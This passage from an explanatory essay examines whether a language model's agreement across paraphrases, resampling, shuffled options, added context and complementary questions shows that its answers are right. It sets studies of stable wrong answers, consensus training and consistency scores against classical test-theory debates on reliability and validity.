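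When L = 1, the assumption is only that the most likely wrong answer is no more probable than all the wrong answers together, which is always true. No answer can pass the threshold, because it would need a share above 1. L is 1 for a model that wrongly replies 1867 to every wording, because all its mistakes are the same answer.

Yes-or-no questions have only one wrong answer, so L is always 1 and a checker can never use this argument for them, even if a thousand wordings all produce "yes". With four options, L is at most 3.

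Assuming that L is at least 2 for a question also rules out the case the checker is worried about, a fixed false belief, in which the model puts all of its probability on a single wrong answer. In the example with 1,000 questions, L is 3 for the 140 that the model guesses. A researcher who measured L on those 140 and applied the resulting threshold of one third to the whole set would accept all 60 false beliefs, because each has a share of 1.00.

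Khanbayov and Kurban recognise that nobody can calculate L for a question without knowing the correct answer, so they suggest measuring it on questions that have an answer key and using the resulting threshold on others. But the proof requires the assumption to hold for each question separately, and a typical value of L does not guarantee that. Among the charts where their models' most common answer was wrong, the median L was between 1.33 and 1.50, and L was exactly 1 for more than a quarter of them. A threshold based on the median would not be a proof, but it might still be a useful rule of thumb with a known error rate.

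The proof also concerns long-run shares, and the most common answer's share tends to be higher in a handful of replies. If a model is evenly split between two wrong years, L is 2 and neither year exceeds the threshold of one half in the long run. But a checker who applied that threshold to four replies would accept a wrong year in 10 cases out of 16.

When the answers are numbers, a checker might take the median instead of the most common answer. Khanbayov and Kurban point out that more wordings then bring the result closer to the centre of the model's own distribution. If the checker accepts only answers within a year of the truth, and the centre is 1867 but the true year is outside that range, extra wordings make her result more likely to be wrong.

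### Whether validity needs reliability

The ceiling suggests that a measurement without any reliability cannot be valid. Stanford AIMS Lab takes the standard position that a procedure giving a different result every time cannot be measuring anything about the model. Pamela Moss questioned the general rule in her 1994 article "Can there be validity without reliability?"

Moss used "reliability" to mean consistency among independent observations that the tester treats as interchangeable, such as the marks of two examiners who do not confer. She pointed out that people make many serious judgements without it. Members of a committee hiring a lecturer, for example, read all the material, argue about what it shows, and give weight to those who know the context best, rather than scoring the application separately and averaging the scores. Moss drew on hermeneutics, the theory of interpretation,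 in which readers understand each part of a text in light of the whole. If a student does well on one task and badly on another, such a reader looks for an interpretation that explains both results instead of counting the difference as error.

Robert Mislevy replied the same year in *Can There Be Reliability Without "Reliability"?* (Mislevy, 1994). He agreed that validity is possible without reliability if reliability means only certain coefficients, such as correlations between raters or KR-20 (a measure of internal consistency for items marked right or wrong), because these indices suit only some problems. But he thought validity is impossible without reliability if reliability means the credibility of the evidence for the intended inference. Someone who uncritically accepts weak evidence may reach a correct conclusion by chance, but Mislevy would not call that conclusion valid.

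The two positions are closer than their titles suggest, since Moss did not argue for accepting unexamined evidence and Mislevy did not insist on a coefficient. Matters, Pitman and O'Brien, who worked for Queensland's school examinations board, argued in *Validity and reliability in educational assessment and testing* (1998) that standardised testing and judgement in context both have a role, but that judgement should have a larger one than it had. Li attributed some of the controversy to inconsistent definitions of reliability and proposed a single conventional one in *The Resolution of Some Paradoxes Related to Reliability and Validity* (2003). The exchange continued in 2004, when the journal that had published Li's article printed Moss's *The Meaning and Consequences of "Reliability"* and a short piece by Mislevy under his original title.

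Ennis had proposed a simpler remedy. He wanted testers to write "consistency" instead of "reliability", and suggested "consistent score" for "true score". In everyday English, a reliable instrument is one people can trust, and nobody would trust a thermometer that always reads two degrees too high. Ennis admitted that after forty years of working with the technical meaning, he still slipped into the ordinary one.

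#### An answer that is right in only some wordings

The dispute matters to the checker when the replies differ. Say three wordings produce 1869 and the fourth produces 1867. The canal did open in 1869, but someone who had asked only one of the first three wordings and believed the reply would have been right partly by luck. In Mislevy's terms, that person's conclusion would be correct but not valid, because a slightly different question would have led to 1867 on equally good evidence.

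A checker who followed Moss would try to find out why the fourth reply differs. She might discover that the fourth question used the word "ready" of the canal, and that this led the model to give the date of an earlier stage of the work. The fourth wording would then not be a paraphrase, and the disagreement would no longer count against 1869. She would have to test this explanation, for instance by using "ready" in questions about other canals whose history she knows, because otherwise she could explain away any reply she didn't like.

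She can also measure the more common answer across many wordings instead of a single reply. Suppose a model gives the correct year in 60 per cent of fair wordings and one particular wrong year in the other 40 per cent. If she takes the more common answer from 15 independently chosen wordings, she will get the correct year 79 per cent of the time. With 101 wordings, she will get it about 98 per cent of the time. The more common answer is then highly consistent and usually right, even though individual replies vary as much as before.

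This works only because the correct year is the more likely of the two. If the model gave the correct year in 40 per cent of wordings, the more common answer from 15 wordings would be right 21 per cent of the time, and from 101 wordings about 2 per cent. Whether the correct year was the more or the less likely one, she would see a split of roughly 60 to 40, and she could not tell from the split which year was correct.

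## How often stable answers are wrong

A researcher with an answer key can put the same questions to a model in several ways, mark the answers, and count how many of the stable ones are wrong. Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026) did this in *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, testing GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 on 200 randomly chosen questions from each of four financial question sets. Three sets are multiple choice, two from levels 1 and 2 of the chartered financial analyst exams and one from an exam for market technicians. The fourth, FinQA, requires calculations from financial tables and has no answer options.

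The models answered each question as written, then answered three variants of it for each of up to ten kinds of variation. These included paraphrasing the question, translating it, shuffling the options, and adding irrelevant text. One language model wrote the variants and another checked them. Zhang and colleagues counted each pairing of a question with a kind of variation as one observation, and collected 23,170.

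Their consistency score runs from 0 to 1 and depends on the entropy of the answers to the original question and its variants. They call a score of 0.8 or more high. If three of four answers match, the score is only 0.59, so on the multiple-choice sets a high score means all four match.

| | Right | Wrong | Total | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High consistency | 19,579 | 1,213 | 20,792 | 5.8% |
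| Low consistency | 1,577 | 801 | 2,378 | 33.7% |
| All observations | 21,156 | 2,014 | 23,170 | 8.7% |

Agreement clearly helps to predict errors here, since answers in the low group are almost six times as likely to be wrong as those in the high group. Accepting only the high group would cut the error rate by a third, from 8.7 to 5.8 per cent. It would also mean rejecting about a tenth of the answers, and two thirds of the rejected answers were right.

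But the group she accepts contains 1,213 of the 2,014 errors, or 60 per cent. In the earlier example of known, believed and guessed answers, only 38 per cent of the errors remained after a check with four wordings.

A stricter threshold would not help much. Zhang and colleagues tried thresholds from 0.50 to 1.00, and the share of all observations that were both consistent and wrong fell only from 7.2 to 5.05 per cent. They take this as evidence that the result does not depend on the threshold. This is partly because four answers cannot produce a score between 0.59 and 1, so moving the threshold within that range changes nothing for a multiple-choice question. The result at 1.00 is stronger evidence, because even someone who insisted on perfect agreement would keep about 58 per cent of the errors.

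### Paraphrases alone

Paraphrase accounts for 165 of the 1,213 stable errors. Stable errors made up 5.3 per cent of all paraphrase observations for GPT 5.5 and 6.4 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5, close to the 5.2 per cent for all ten kinds of variation together. Zhang and colleagues do not break down the right answers by kind of variation, so the error rate among stable answers to paraphrases can't be worked out from their tables.

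In 113 of the 165 cases, or 68.5 per cent, the model gave an identical wrong answer every time. Across all kinds of variation, the figure is 77.7 per cent. The lower figure for paraphrases may mostly reflect how many of the paraphrased questions came from FinQA, rather than an effect of rewording. The three multiple-choice sets have 248, 317 and 377 stable errors, which add up to 942, exactly the number of identical errors in the whole study. The remaining 271 stable errors match FinQA's total. It looks as if every stable multiple-choice error counted as identical and no FinQA error did, perhaps because the scoring treated "12.5%" and "0.125" as agreeing but not identical.

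FinQA also has the largest share of stable errors. Of the models' errors on it, 83 per cent had high consistency, compared with 48 per cent for the level 1 analyst questions and about 60 per cent for the other two sets. The four sets have similar error rates, roughly 8 to 9 per cent, so someone who knew only the error rate couldn't have predicted these differences.

### Errors that both models make

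Zhang and colleagues also compared the two models on 4,264 items that both had answered. If the models' errors were unrelated, both would be expected to get about 45 items wrong. Both gave a stable wrong answer on 159, 3.54 times as many. That ratio probably understates the overlap, because the 45 appears to cover shared errors of any kind, and the models had 282 of those.

Two models can share an error without having learned the same falsehood. Both tend to get hard questions wrong, much as many pupils who have never met miss the same hard exam question. If the answer key is wrong, two models that consistently give the right answer will also appear to share a stable error.

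### How far the finance figures reach

Zhang and colleagues work for Vanguard, an investment company, and published the study as a preprint. It covers one field, and the rates may differ in law, medicine or history.

The 23,170 observations also come from only 800 questions, so each question appears about 29 times. If a question always had the same outcome, the 2,014 errors would come from about 70 questions. The percentages are still the best estimates from these data, but they are much less certain than they would be if the observations were independent, as the study's significance tests assume.

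Negation, one of the ten kinds of variation, isn't a paraphrase, because it reverses the question and so changes the correct answer. It accounts for only 42 of the stable errors, and removing them would hardly affect the totals. Other kinds, such as added context, aren't paraphrases either, but they keep the correct answer the same.

The error rate among stable answers can also be far higher than 5.8 per cent. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, cites an audit by Kaihua Ding in which GPT-4.1 answered graduate-level science questions many times. When more than 80 per cent of its replies agreed, it was wrong 48 per cent of the time. The audit used resampling, and students on a graduate course collected the data without recording the exact model versions, so the 48 per cent is rough. Part of the agreement came from the position of the answer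 options. When Ding shuffled them, the accuracy of the majority answer fell from 0.50 to 0.29.

### Right in every wording, in some, or in none

Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, tested only paraphrases, mostly without answer options. They gave 13 models questions from two factual and two mathematical question sets. GPT-4.1 mini wrote the paraphrases. The researchers discarded any that shared at least 80 per cent of their words with the original, then had GPT-4.1 mini and a second model check that the meaning had not changed. Five people judged about 1,250 of the pairs and agreed with the automatic verdict in 92 to 98 per cent of cases. The tested models always chose their most likely next word, which removed nearly all the chance variation that resampling would show.

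SimpleQA consists of short factual questions, and TruthfulQA tests whether models repeat common human misconceptions. The table shows the percentage of questions that four of the models answered correctly in the original wording, in every wording, and in at least one wording.

| Model | Question set | Original wording | All wordings | At least one wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | SimpleQA | 9.1 | 2.1 | 14.8 |
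| GPT-4o | SimpleQA | 19.8 | 7.6 | 31.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | SimpleQA | 38.3 | 25.0 | 49.2 |
| GPT-3.5 | TruthfulQA | 52.3 | 29.8 | 69.0 |
| GPT-4o | TruthfulQA | 56.6 | 40.2 | 72.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | TruthfulQA | 76.3 | 58.5 | 85.7 |
| Qwen3 32B, reasoning | TruthfulQA | 81.8 | 69.8 | 87.6 |

Most of these changes do not show up in overall accuracy. On SimpleQA, GPT-4.1 scored 38.3 per cent with the original wordings and 38.4 per cent when Faghih and colleagues took the most common grade across all wordings. But the two grades differed for 13.9 per cent of the questions. With rewording, the model lost credit for some questions and gained it for about as many others.

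Faghih and colleagues credit a model with "latent knowledge" if it answers a question correctly in at least one wording. They argue that a lucky guess is very unlikely when the model has to produce its own answer, since a guess at the capital of France could be any of thousands of cities. This argument is less convincing when the model has narrowed the answer down. If it is choosing among five likely years and each wording produces a fresh guess, it has an 83 per cent chance of giving the right year at least once in eight wordings. A checker without an answer key would also not know which of the eight replies to believe.

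The table also shows that the results depend heavily on the questions, as the earlier example with easy and obscure questions would lead us to expect. GPT-4.1 was never right, under any wording, on 50.8 per cent of SimpleQA questions and 14.3 per cent of TruthfulQA questions. Among the questions on which rewording never changed whether it was right, it was never right on two thirds in SimpleQA and a fifth in TruthfulQA. These shares are not error rates for a paraphrase check, because "never right" covers more than one kind of failure.

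### Wrong every time, but with different answers

Suppose a model is wrong about the Suez Canal in all four wordings. It might reply 1867 four times, or 1867, 1871, 1859 and 1865. A researcher with an answer key would mark every reply wrong in both cases. The checker, who compares the replies only with each other, would accept the first set and reject the second.

Faghih and colleagues graded answers to factual questions as correct, incorrect or not attempted. By this measure, a model that gives four different wrong years is perfectly stable, as is one that declines to answer every time. For the mathematics questions, they also compared the numbers themselves. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, two randomly chosen wordings gave GPT-3.5 different grades 13 per cent of the time but different answers 35 per cent of the time. The 22-point difference comes from pairs in which both answers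 were wrong but did not match.

GPT-3.5 was wrong in 56.7 per cent of wordings on average. In 13 per cent of pairs of wordings, one reply was right and the other wrong. Those pairs account for 6.5 points of the error rate, so both replies were wrong in about 50 per cent of pairs. The two wrong answers differed in 22 per cent of all pairs, and a check with two wordings would have caught these. It would have missed the remaining 28 per cent or so, where both replies gave the same wrong answer.

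GPT-3.5 is an old model. The gap between the two measures is small for stronger models, largely because they make few errors on these problems. For GPT-4.1 the figures are 3 and 5 per cent, which are weak evidence about its errors on harder questions.

Answer format also affects what the checker can detect. Wrong answers can vary much more on an open question about a year than on a yes-or-no question, so the checker has a better chance of noticing that the model lacks the knowledge to answer.

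### Models that always choose the same option

Before either of these studies, Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025) asked in *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* whether more consistent models are also more accurate. They paraphrased almost 53,000 multiple-choice questions from six benchmarks, five times each, and gave them to 34 models. On average, a model chose the same option for every wording of roughly 70 to 85 per cent of the questions, depending on the benchmark.

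Among models with more than about 15 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), consistency and accuracy had a correlation of 0.79. Among smaller models, the correlation was −0.51, so the more consistent ones tended to be less accurate.

Lunardi and colleagues suggest that the small models repeat themselves because they understand little of the question. An even simpler explanation is that some of them may pick the same option number every time. Six of the 34 models have almost the same accuracy as one another on every benchmark (about 0.22 on one, 0.25 on another, 0.27 on a third), with an average of 0.24. Six models from different developers are unlikely to know the same fraction of each subject. But if all six always picked the same option number, each would score the share of questions for which that option was right. Such a model would be perfectly consistent on any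 paraphrase that kept the options in the same order.

The positive correlation between accuracy and consistency among larger models is partly arithmetic. A model that answers 95 per cent of questions correctly in each of two wordings must be right in both on at least 90 per cent, so at least that many of its answers match. A model that is right half the time has no such minimum. High accuracy therefore raises consistency whether or not consistency predicts accuracy.

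Each point in these correlations is also one model on one benchmark, so a checker can use the correlations to choose a model but not to judge whether a particular stable answer is right. Zhang and colleagues' two models are both highly consistent and highly accurate, yet most of the errors they make are stable.

### Reasoning before answering

Many recent models can write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. In the Qwen3 family, users can switch this on or off without changing the model. Althoubi used this switch to study how reasoning affects wrong answers in two versions of Qwen3, with 8 billion and 32 billion parameters. Each version answered 1,171 problems in mathematics, science and other subjects eight times in both modes. The wording stayed the same, so this was resampling.

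Althoubi measured how much the errors cluster with an index calculated from only the wrong replies to each problem. The index is the probability that two of these replies, chosen at random, give the same answer. If a model gives five wrong replies to a problem, three of them 1867 and two 1871, there are 5 × 4 = 20 ordered pairs, of which 3 × 2 + 2 × 1 = 8 match, so the index is 8/20 = 0.40.

Reasoning raised the index in all ten comparisons, which covered two model sizes and five sets of problems. The median increase was 0.13. On MATH-500, the index rose from 0.38 to 0.51 for the smaller model and from 0.30 to 0.49 for the larger. The models made fewer errors with reasoning, so the two modes might have been wrong on different kinds of problem. To control for this, Althoubi repeated the comparison using only problems that both modes had failed at least twice. The index still rose in all nine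 comparisons that had enough such problems.

But reasoning also reduced the number of problems on which a wrong answer could win a vote. Without reasoning, the models got fewer than half of their replies right on an average of 37 per cent of the problems. With reasoning, this fell to 14 per cent. On the problems where a wrong answer could still win, the wrong replies were more likely to match.

With reasoning, agreement was a slightly worse guide to which answers were right. In a randomly chosen pair of one correctly answered and one wrongly answered MATH-500 problem, the smaller model had higher agreement on the correct one 95 per cent of the time without reasoning and 92 per cent with it. On the other four sets together, the figures were 87 and 81 per cent. The larger model showed the same pattern, but less consistently on individual sets, and agreement was a better guide with reasoning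 on two of the five.

These differences are small and come from two versions of one model family. Several of the ten increases in the index are too uncertain to count as evidence individually, and Althoubi bases the conclusion on the index rising in all ten cases. The study also doesn't show that reasoning makes wrong answers more stable under rewording, although a model that keeps giving the same wrong answer when a question is repeated might well do so when the question is reworded.

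Faghih and colleagues tested the Qwen3 models on paraphrases with and without reasoning. On TruthfulQA, reasoning raised the share of questions that the 32-billion-parameter version answered correctly in the original wording from 65 to 82 per cent, and the share it answered correctly in every wording from 44 to 70 per cent. The share it never got right fell from about 25 to 12 per cent. The results for the two modes cover somewhat different questions, because Faghih and colleagues kept only answers on which several judges agreed, but the gains are large. A stable answer was therefore more likely to be right with reasoning, even if the remaining errors are more tightly clustered.

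With older models, consistency sometimes fell. Lunardi and colleagues had some of these models reason through each question five times and took a vote on the answer. Accuracy usually rose by less than three percentage points, while consistency across paraphrases fell by about 7 per cent.

### Removing part of a model

Flouro and Chadwick (2026), in *Hallucinations Live in Variance*, tried to make Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, more consistent by removing some of its parameters in stages. After each stage they retrained the remaining model to imitate a larger one, so any change in behaviour may come from the retraining as well as the removal.

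They asked each question in ten wordings and recorded the share of replies that gave the most common answer. This share averaged 23.8 per cent for the original model, so its most common answer typically appeared in only two or three of the ten replies. The average was 55.9 per cent after they removed 32 per cent of the parameters. It then fell to 46.4 per cent at the next stage they report and rose to 51.4 per cent at the last, so the peak may be partly due to chance.

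Flouro and Chadwick report that perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, improved, but they don't report whether accuracy changed. A model can predict text better and still get more facts wrong. In one of their examples, they asked for the largest planet. The original model's answers included Jupiter, Neptune and Saturn, and none appeared more than twice. The smaller model produced "the largest planet is the sun" six times out of ten. Agreement had tripled, but anyone who took the most common reply would now get a wrong answer.

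A separate test used 50 arithmetic problems and 50 factual questions. On the arithmetic problems, agreement rose only slightly, from 0.296 to 0.316, and Flouro and Chadwick attribute part of the original model's disagreement to differences in the format of its answers. On the factual questions, agreement fell from 0.440 to 0.232, which they attribute to the model collapsing onto wrong answers. That explanation fits the example of the sun but not the drop in average agreement, since a model that had collapsed onto a single wrong answer per question would show higher agreement.

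Their title depends on defining "hallucination" as only those errors that change with the wording. They classify a stable wrong answer as bias or missing knowledge. Under that definition, greater stability reduces hallucination even if every answer is wrong. They warn readers never to improve stability without also measuring accuracy. Yet in their proposed scale for assessing AI systems, they set average agreement above 0.9 as the minimum for safety components and put the need for an accuracy check in a note underneath. The study is a preprint from the company SparseTech, which has applied for a patent on its compression method.

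### Training a model to agree with itself

A developer can train a model on its own most common answers instead of removing parameters. She doesn't need an answer key, because she asks each question in several versions, uses the most common reply as the label, and trains the model to give that reply to every version.

Khanbayov and Kurban redrew charts in eight styles. Before any training, agreement across the styles was a better guide to right answers than resampling. It was also a better guide than the probabilities the models assigned to their own answers on two of the three models, and about as good on the third. But when Khanbayov and Kurban trained a model on its own consensus, accuracy fell in all five runs. The size of the fall varied a lot between runs, so only the direction is well established.

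Kaya and colleagues had reported the opposite. They trained on consensus answers to altered versions of ordinary images and found gains on nine benchmarks.

Khanbayov and Kurban's explanation is that agreement helps only if a model's errors are scattered, and that training for agreement removes the scatter. Training spreads the most common answer to the remaining versions of a question, and that answer can be the right one even with a modest share if the wrong replies all differ, but it will be a wrong one if most of the wrong replies are the same. Their models' errors on charts were already quite concentrated. This is a plausible reason for the two studies' opposite results, but the studies also differ in models, images and details of method, which could contribute.

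An example shows how the training changes the signal. Suppose a model answers eight versions of each of 100 questions. On 70 questions, it gives the right answer seven times and a wrong one once. On the other 30, it gives the same wrong answer five times and the right one three times.

| | Before training | After perfect training on the consensus |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the commonest answer, 70 questions | 0.875 | 1.00 |
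| Share of the commonest answer, 30 questions | 0.625 | 1.00 |
| Average share | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| Accuracy of a single reply | 72.5% | 70% |

Before training, a checker who rejected every answer with a share below 0.75 would have caught all 30 wrong answers. After training, she can catch none of them, because the replies to each of the 100 questions are unanimous. Accuracy drops only slightly, from 580 correct replies out of 800 to 560.

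Even that small drop occurs only because, in this example, the most common answer is right less often than a single reply. On the charts, the most common answer was right more often, so a model that learned only to give its own most common answer should have become more accurate on the charts it trained on. The loss that Khanbayov and Kurban found must come from something else the model learned in training, perhaps a general preference for certain answers that it then applied to other charts.

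### The attenuation paradox

Test theorists knew long before language models that making scores more consistent can make them less informative. Jane Loevinger named this problem in *The Attenuation Paradox in Test Theory* (1954). In the test of ten equally hard problems described earlier, removing all luck raised the reliability from 0.83 to 1 but lowered the correlation with ability from 0.89 to 0.80. This is a paradox because random error weakens, or "attenuates", the correlation between test scores and whatever they should predict, so removing the error should strengthen it.

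This happens because the problems become copies of one another. Without luck, all ten divide the pupils at the same level of ability, so the last nine add no information to the first. A tester can avoid this by varying the difficulty. If the ten problems divide the pupils into eleven equal groups, from those who can solve none to those who can solve all, then even without luck the total score correlates with ability at about 0.97.

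Training on consensus has a similar effect on paraphrases. Before training, different versions of a question produce somewhat different replies, and the amount of disagreement gives some indication of whether the most common answer is right. After training, every version produces the same reply, so asking a second version adds no information.

The comparison is limited because consensus training changes the model, whereas Loevinger's paradox concerns the test and leaves the pupils' knowledge of arithmetic unchanged. In the example, the training eliminates the 90 right replies the model gave to the 30 questions it usually got wrong. The tester can still write problems of different difficulty, but a checker who adds more paraphrases will only collect more copies of the same answer.

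## Checks that differ more than a paraphrase does

To catch a wrong answer that survives every rewording, a checker has to change more than the words of the question. *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, a 1959 paper on psychological tests by Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske, explains why. It places reliability and validity at opposite ends of a continuum. Reliability is agreement between two attempts to measure the same trait by methods as similar as possible, while agreement between attempts to measure it by methods as different as possible is evidence of validity.

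Similar methods share systematic errors. Two thermometers from one faulty batch may both show 22 in a room at 20 degrees. A thermometer from another maker is less likely to have the same error, so if it also shows 22, the room is probably at 22 degrees.

### Two skills and two methods

Suppose that a school measures arithmetic and spelling, each with a written test and with a rating by the teacher. Every set of marks has a variance of 100. The pupil's skill in the subject accounts for 40 and random error for 20. The other 40 comes from the method. On the written tests, it reflects how well a pupil copes with working against the clock, and in the ratings, the teacher's general impression of her. The two skills correlate at 0.25, and the method effects are unrelated to the skills and to each other. The marks then correlate as follows:

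| | Arithmetic test | Spelling test | Arithmetic rating | Spelling rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic test | (0.80) | | | |
| Spelling test | 0.50 | (0.80) | | |
| Arithmetic rating | 0.40 | 0.10 | (0.80) | |
| Spelling rating | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.50 | (0.80) |

This is a multitrait-multimethod matrix. The figures in brackets are reliabilities, such as the correlation between two parallel forms of the arithmetic test. The 0.40 figures are correlations between two different measures of the same skill. Campbell and Fiske called this kind of agreement convergent validity.

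The arithmetic test correlates more closely with the spelling test, at 0.50, than with the teacher's rating of arithmetic, so how the school measured a pupil matters more than which skill it measured. When both the skill and the method differ, the correlation is only 0.10. The relationship between the two skills can therefore explain only 0.10 of the 0.50, and the other 0.40 comes from the shared method. A school that gave only two forms of the arithmetic test would find a correlation of 0.80 but could not tell that half of it came from the method.

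A checker with one question cannot calculate correlations, but she can make the same two comparisons by asking her question with a different method and asking different questions with the same method. If a model answers "yes" to nearly all of 50 assorted questions, half of which she wrote to have the correct answer "no", its "yes" to her own question is weak evidence that "yes" is correct.

### From resampling to an outside source

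Checks on a model fall into a rough order by how much they change:

| Check | What changes | Errors it can expose | Errors it leaves in place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resampling | Only chance | Random error | All systematic errors |
| Paraphrase | The wording | Answers that depend on one phrasing | False beliefs, habits tied to the answer format |
| New option order or format | The position, labels or layout | A preference for a letter or position | False beliefs about the content |
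| Added context | The text around the question | Answers that neighbouring text can shift | False beliefs that hold in any context |
| Complementary question | Which reply would be right | A tendency to say yes or to give high probabilities | False beliefs that the model applies consistently |
| Another model | The training | Mistakes peculiar to one model | Mistakes that both models learned |
| Outside source | Where the information comes from | False beliefs from training | Mistakes that the source shares with the training text |

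The order is approximate. A new layout, such as Khanbayov and Kurban's redrawn charts, can affect a model's answers more than an added sentence does. Two models with different names may also be similar if they were trained on much the same text.

### Shuffling the options

If a model chooses option C in most of its replies, the cause may be the option's content or its position as third in the list. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) separated these two explanations using 48 graduate-level science questions, with each letter being the correct answer to 12 of them. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini answered each question 50 times with the options in their original order and 50 times in each of two random orders.

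The most common answer had the same content in all three orders on 56 per cent of the questions for GPT-4.1 but only 35 per cent for GPT-4.1 mini. With 48 questions, each percentage has a margin of error of about 13 points. Some of the changes between orders may also be due to chance, since a nearly even split among 50 replies can reverse on a second run.

The fall in accuracy from 0.50 to 0.29 mentioned earlier was for GPT-4.1 mini. The 95 per cent intervals for those two figures, 0.35 to 0.65 and 0.19 to 0.41, overlap. GPT-4.1 fell less, from 0.46 to 0.39. A preference for certain letters would not by itself explain a fall, because the correct answers were originally spread evenly over the letters. The models may have been trained on these published questions in their original order, or the fall may be partly chance.

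Ding also counted how often the models chose each letter across all the questions, which compares different questions asked by the same method. Both models chose D only about 15 or 16 per cent of the time, before and after shuffling, compared with 25 per cent for an even spread. Shuffling exposes this bias but not a factual error about chemistry, because a model that treats a false statement as true will pick it whichever letter it has.

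### Adding a neutral sentence

Wu, Jiang and Aragam (2026), in *Is This Your Final Answer?*, did not change the question but put a sentence in front of it. The sentence was meant to be on the same topic but have no bearing on the answer. For example, before asking which EP the singer Rosalía released in 2019, they told the model that an artist might release an EP in any year of a career. They collected 30 replies to the plain question and 30 to versions with added sentences.

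Their main score compares how the two sets of replies are distributed. When answers either match or do not, it is

Score = 1 − ½ × (sum of the squared differences between each answer's two shares)

If the model always replies 1869 to the plain question and always 1867 after an added sentence, both shares change by 1, and the score is 0. If it gives each answer half the time in both conditions, neither share changes, and the score is 1. Resampling would have shown that this second model is undecided. Wu and colleagues also tried a simpler score, the rate at which a plain reply matches a reply with added context, which would be 0.50 for the undecided model. On SimpleQA, the set of short factual questions, the simpler score predicted correctness almost as well.

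To compare checks, they used the probability that a question the model usually gets right has a higher score than one it usually gets wrong. A useless check would have a figure of 0.50 and a perfect one 1.00. These are the results on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice set about everyday knowledge:

| Model | Resampling | Paraphrase | Added context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.737 | 0.703 | 0.741 |
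| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.552 | 0.552 | 0.584 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.558 | 0.509 | 0.688 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.571 | 0.569 | 0.705 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.597 | 0.547 | 0.731 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.650 | 0.637 | 0.721 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.583 | 0.566 | 0.691 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 0.662 | 0.704 | 0.690 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.675 | 0.680 | 0.684 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.703 | 0.686 | 0.738 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.722 | 0.719 | 0.745 |
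| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.780 | 0.742 | 0.813 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 0.752 | 0.762 | 0.791 |
| Mistral Small | 0.613 | 0.631 | 0.722 |
| Mistral Medium 3 | 0.562 | 0.524 | 0.742 |
| Mistral Large | 0.577 | 0.618 | 0.760 |

Added context did best for 15 of the 16 models, and paraphrase did best for GPT-4.1 nano. Paraphrase beat resampling for five models and tied with it for one. On a set of high-school statistics questions, paraphrase scored slightly higher than added context for three models: GPT-4.1 nano (0.516 against 0.493), Gemma 3 4B (0.596 against 0.595) and Mistral Small (0.521 against 0.515). Most of these figures are so close to 0.50 that neither check was much use.

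Many of the study's other paraphrase figures do not look like separate measurements. On SVAMP, a set of arithmetic problems, the paraphrase figure is exactly 0.020 below the resampling figure for all 16 models. On SimpleQA and a set of coding problems, all four of the study's measures get worse or better by the same amount within each model, apart from rounding. On a biography-writing task, the differences between paraphrase and resampling repeat those on the statistics questions, so at least one of those two sets is also doubtful. The study's evidence that paraphrase does worse than resampling therefore comes mainly from CommonsenseQA, where the averages are 0.634 and 0.643.

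The comparison between added context and resampling does not depend on these figures. Averaged over the models, added context scored higher than resampling on all six question sets, by 0.015 to 0.079. The added sentence hardly needs to suit the question. Random web text scored 0.801 on SimpleQA, against 0.823 for sentences written by GPT-4.1 and 0.792 for resampling.

A false belief can survive this check too. Wu and colleagues found a sizeable cluster of statistics questions that the models usually got wrong but answered in much the same way with and without the added sentence.

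### Asking for the opposite

A checker might ask a model for the probability that the Suez Canal opened in 1869, and then, in a fresh session, for the probability that it opened in some other year. The two should add up to 1. Suppose that the model leans towards whatever claim the question contains. If p is the probability it would give without this tilt, and a is the size of the tilt, the replies are

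First reply = p + a

Second reply = (1 − p) + a

and they add up to 1 + 2a. A paraphrase of the first question would produce p + a again, so the checker would not notice the tilt. With the complementary question she can measure it, and she can also remove it. Subtracting the second reply from 1 gives p − a, and the average of p + a and p − a is p. If the model believes that the canal opened in 1867, though, p is close to 0, and the two replies may be perfectly consistent. So are the replies of a model that says 0.5 to everything.

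Imel and Qi (2026), in *Do "True" and "False" Add Up to One?*, compared complementary questions with paraphrases on three small models, Qwen3-4B, Llama-3.2-3B and Gemma-3-4B. They invented 24 situations with exactly two possible outcomes, such as a token that is either red or blue, and wrote one paraphrase of each claim. They were studying simulations in which copies of a model exchange opinions, so each request also contained the copy's earlier probability and those of its neighbours. For the complementary claim, they replaced each of these probabilities with 1 minus its value.

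Each model answered with and without evidence of what had happened. In all six combinations, the two complementary replies missed a sum of 1 by two to ten times as much as a paraphrase changed the reply. Chance does not explain this gap. In a follow-up on six of the situations, Llama's replies with evidence still missed 1 by 0.168 after averaging 80 replies to each question. Trouble with the word "not" does not explain it either, because the main test described both outcomes without negation. Adding "not" to the second claim widened the gap for Qwen and Llama but narrowed it for Gemma.

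Many pairs were still consistent. With evidence, 215 of Qwen's 288 pairs of replies added up to exactly 1, as did 210 of Llama's. The comparison covers only three small models and one paraphrase per claim, and no human judges checked whether the complementary sentences were as easy to understand as the paraphrases.

A constant tilt is too simple a description of these models. On 48 real claims from fact-checkers, the sum of Qwen's two probabilities exceeded 1 by an average of 0.35 when the claim was true but by only 0.02 when it was false. Averaging the two replies guarantees consistency, but the average is not always more accurate than the replies to the better of the two questions. In simulations that fed the averages back to the models for five rounds, the final result was more accurate than the better question's replies for only one of the three models.

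### A second model and an outside source

All these checks put their questions to one model, so its training is part of the method throughout. A second model can expose mistakes that are peculiar to the first. In a small exploratory test, Ding compared GPT-4.1 with three Claude models on 46 of the science questions:

| Compared with GPT-4.1 | Questions both got wrong | Same wrong option | Share expected by chance |
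|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15 | 10 (67%) | 31% |
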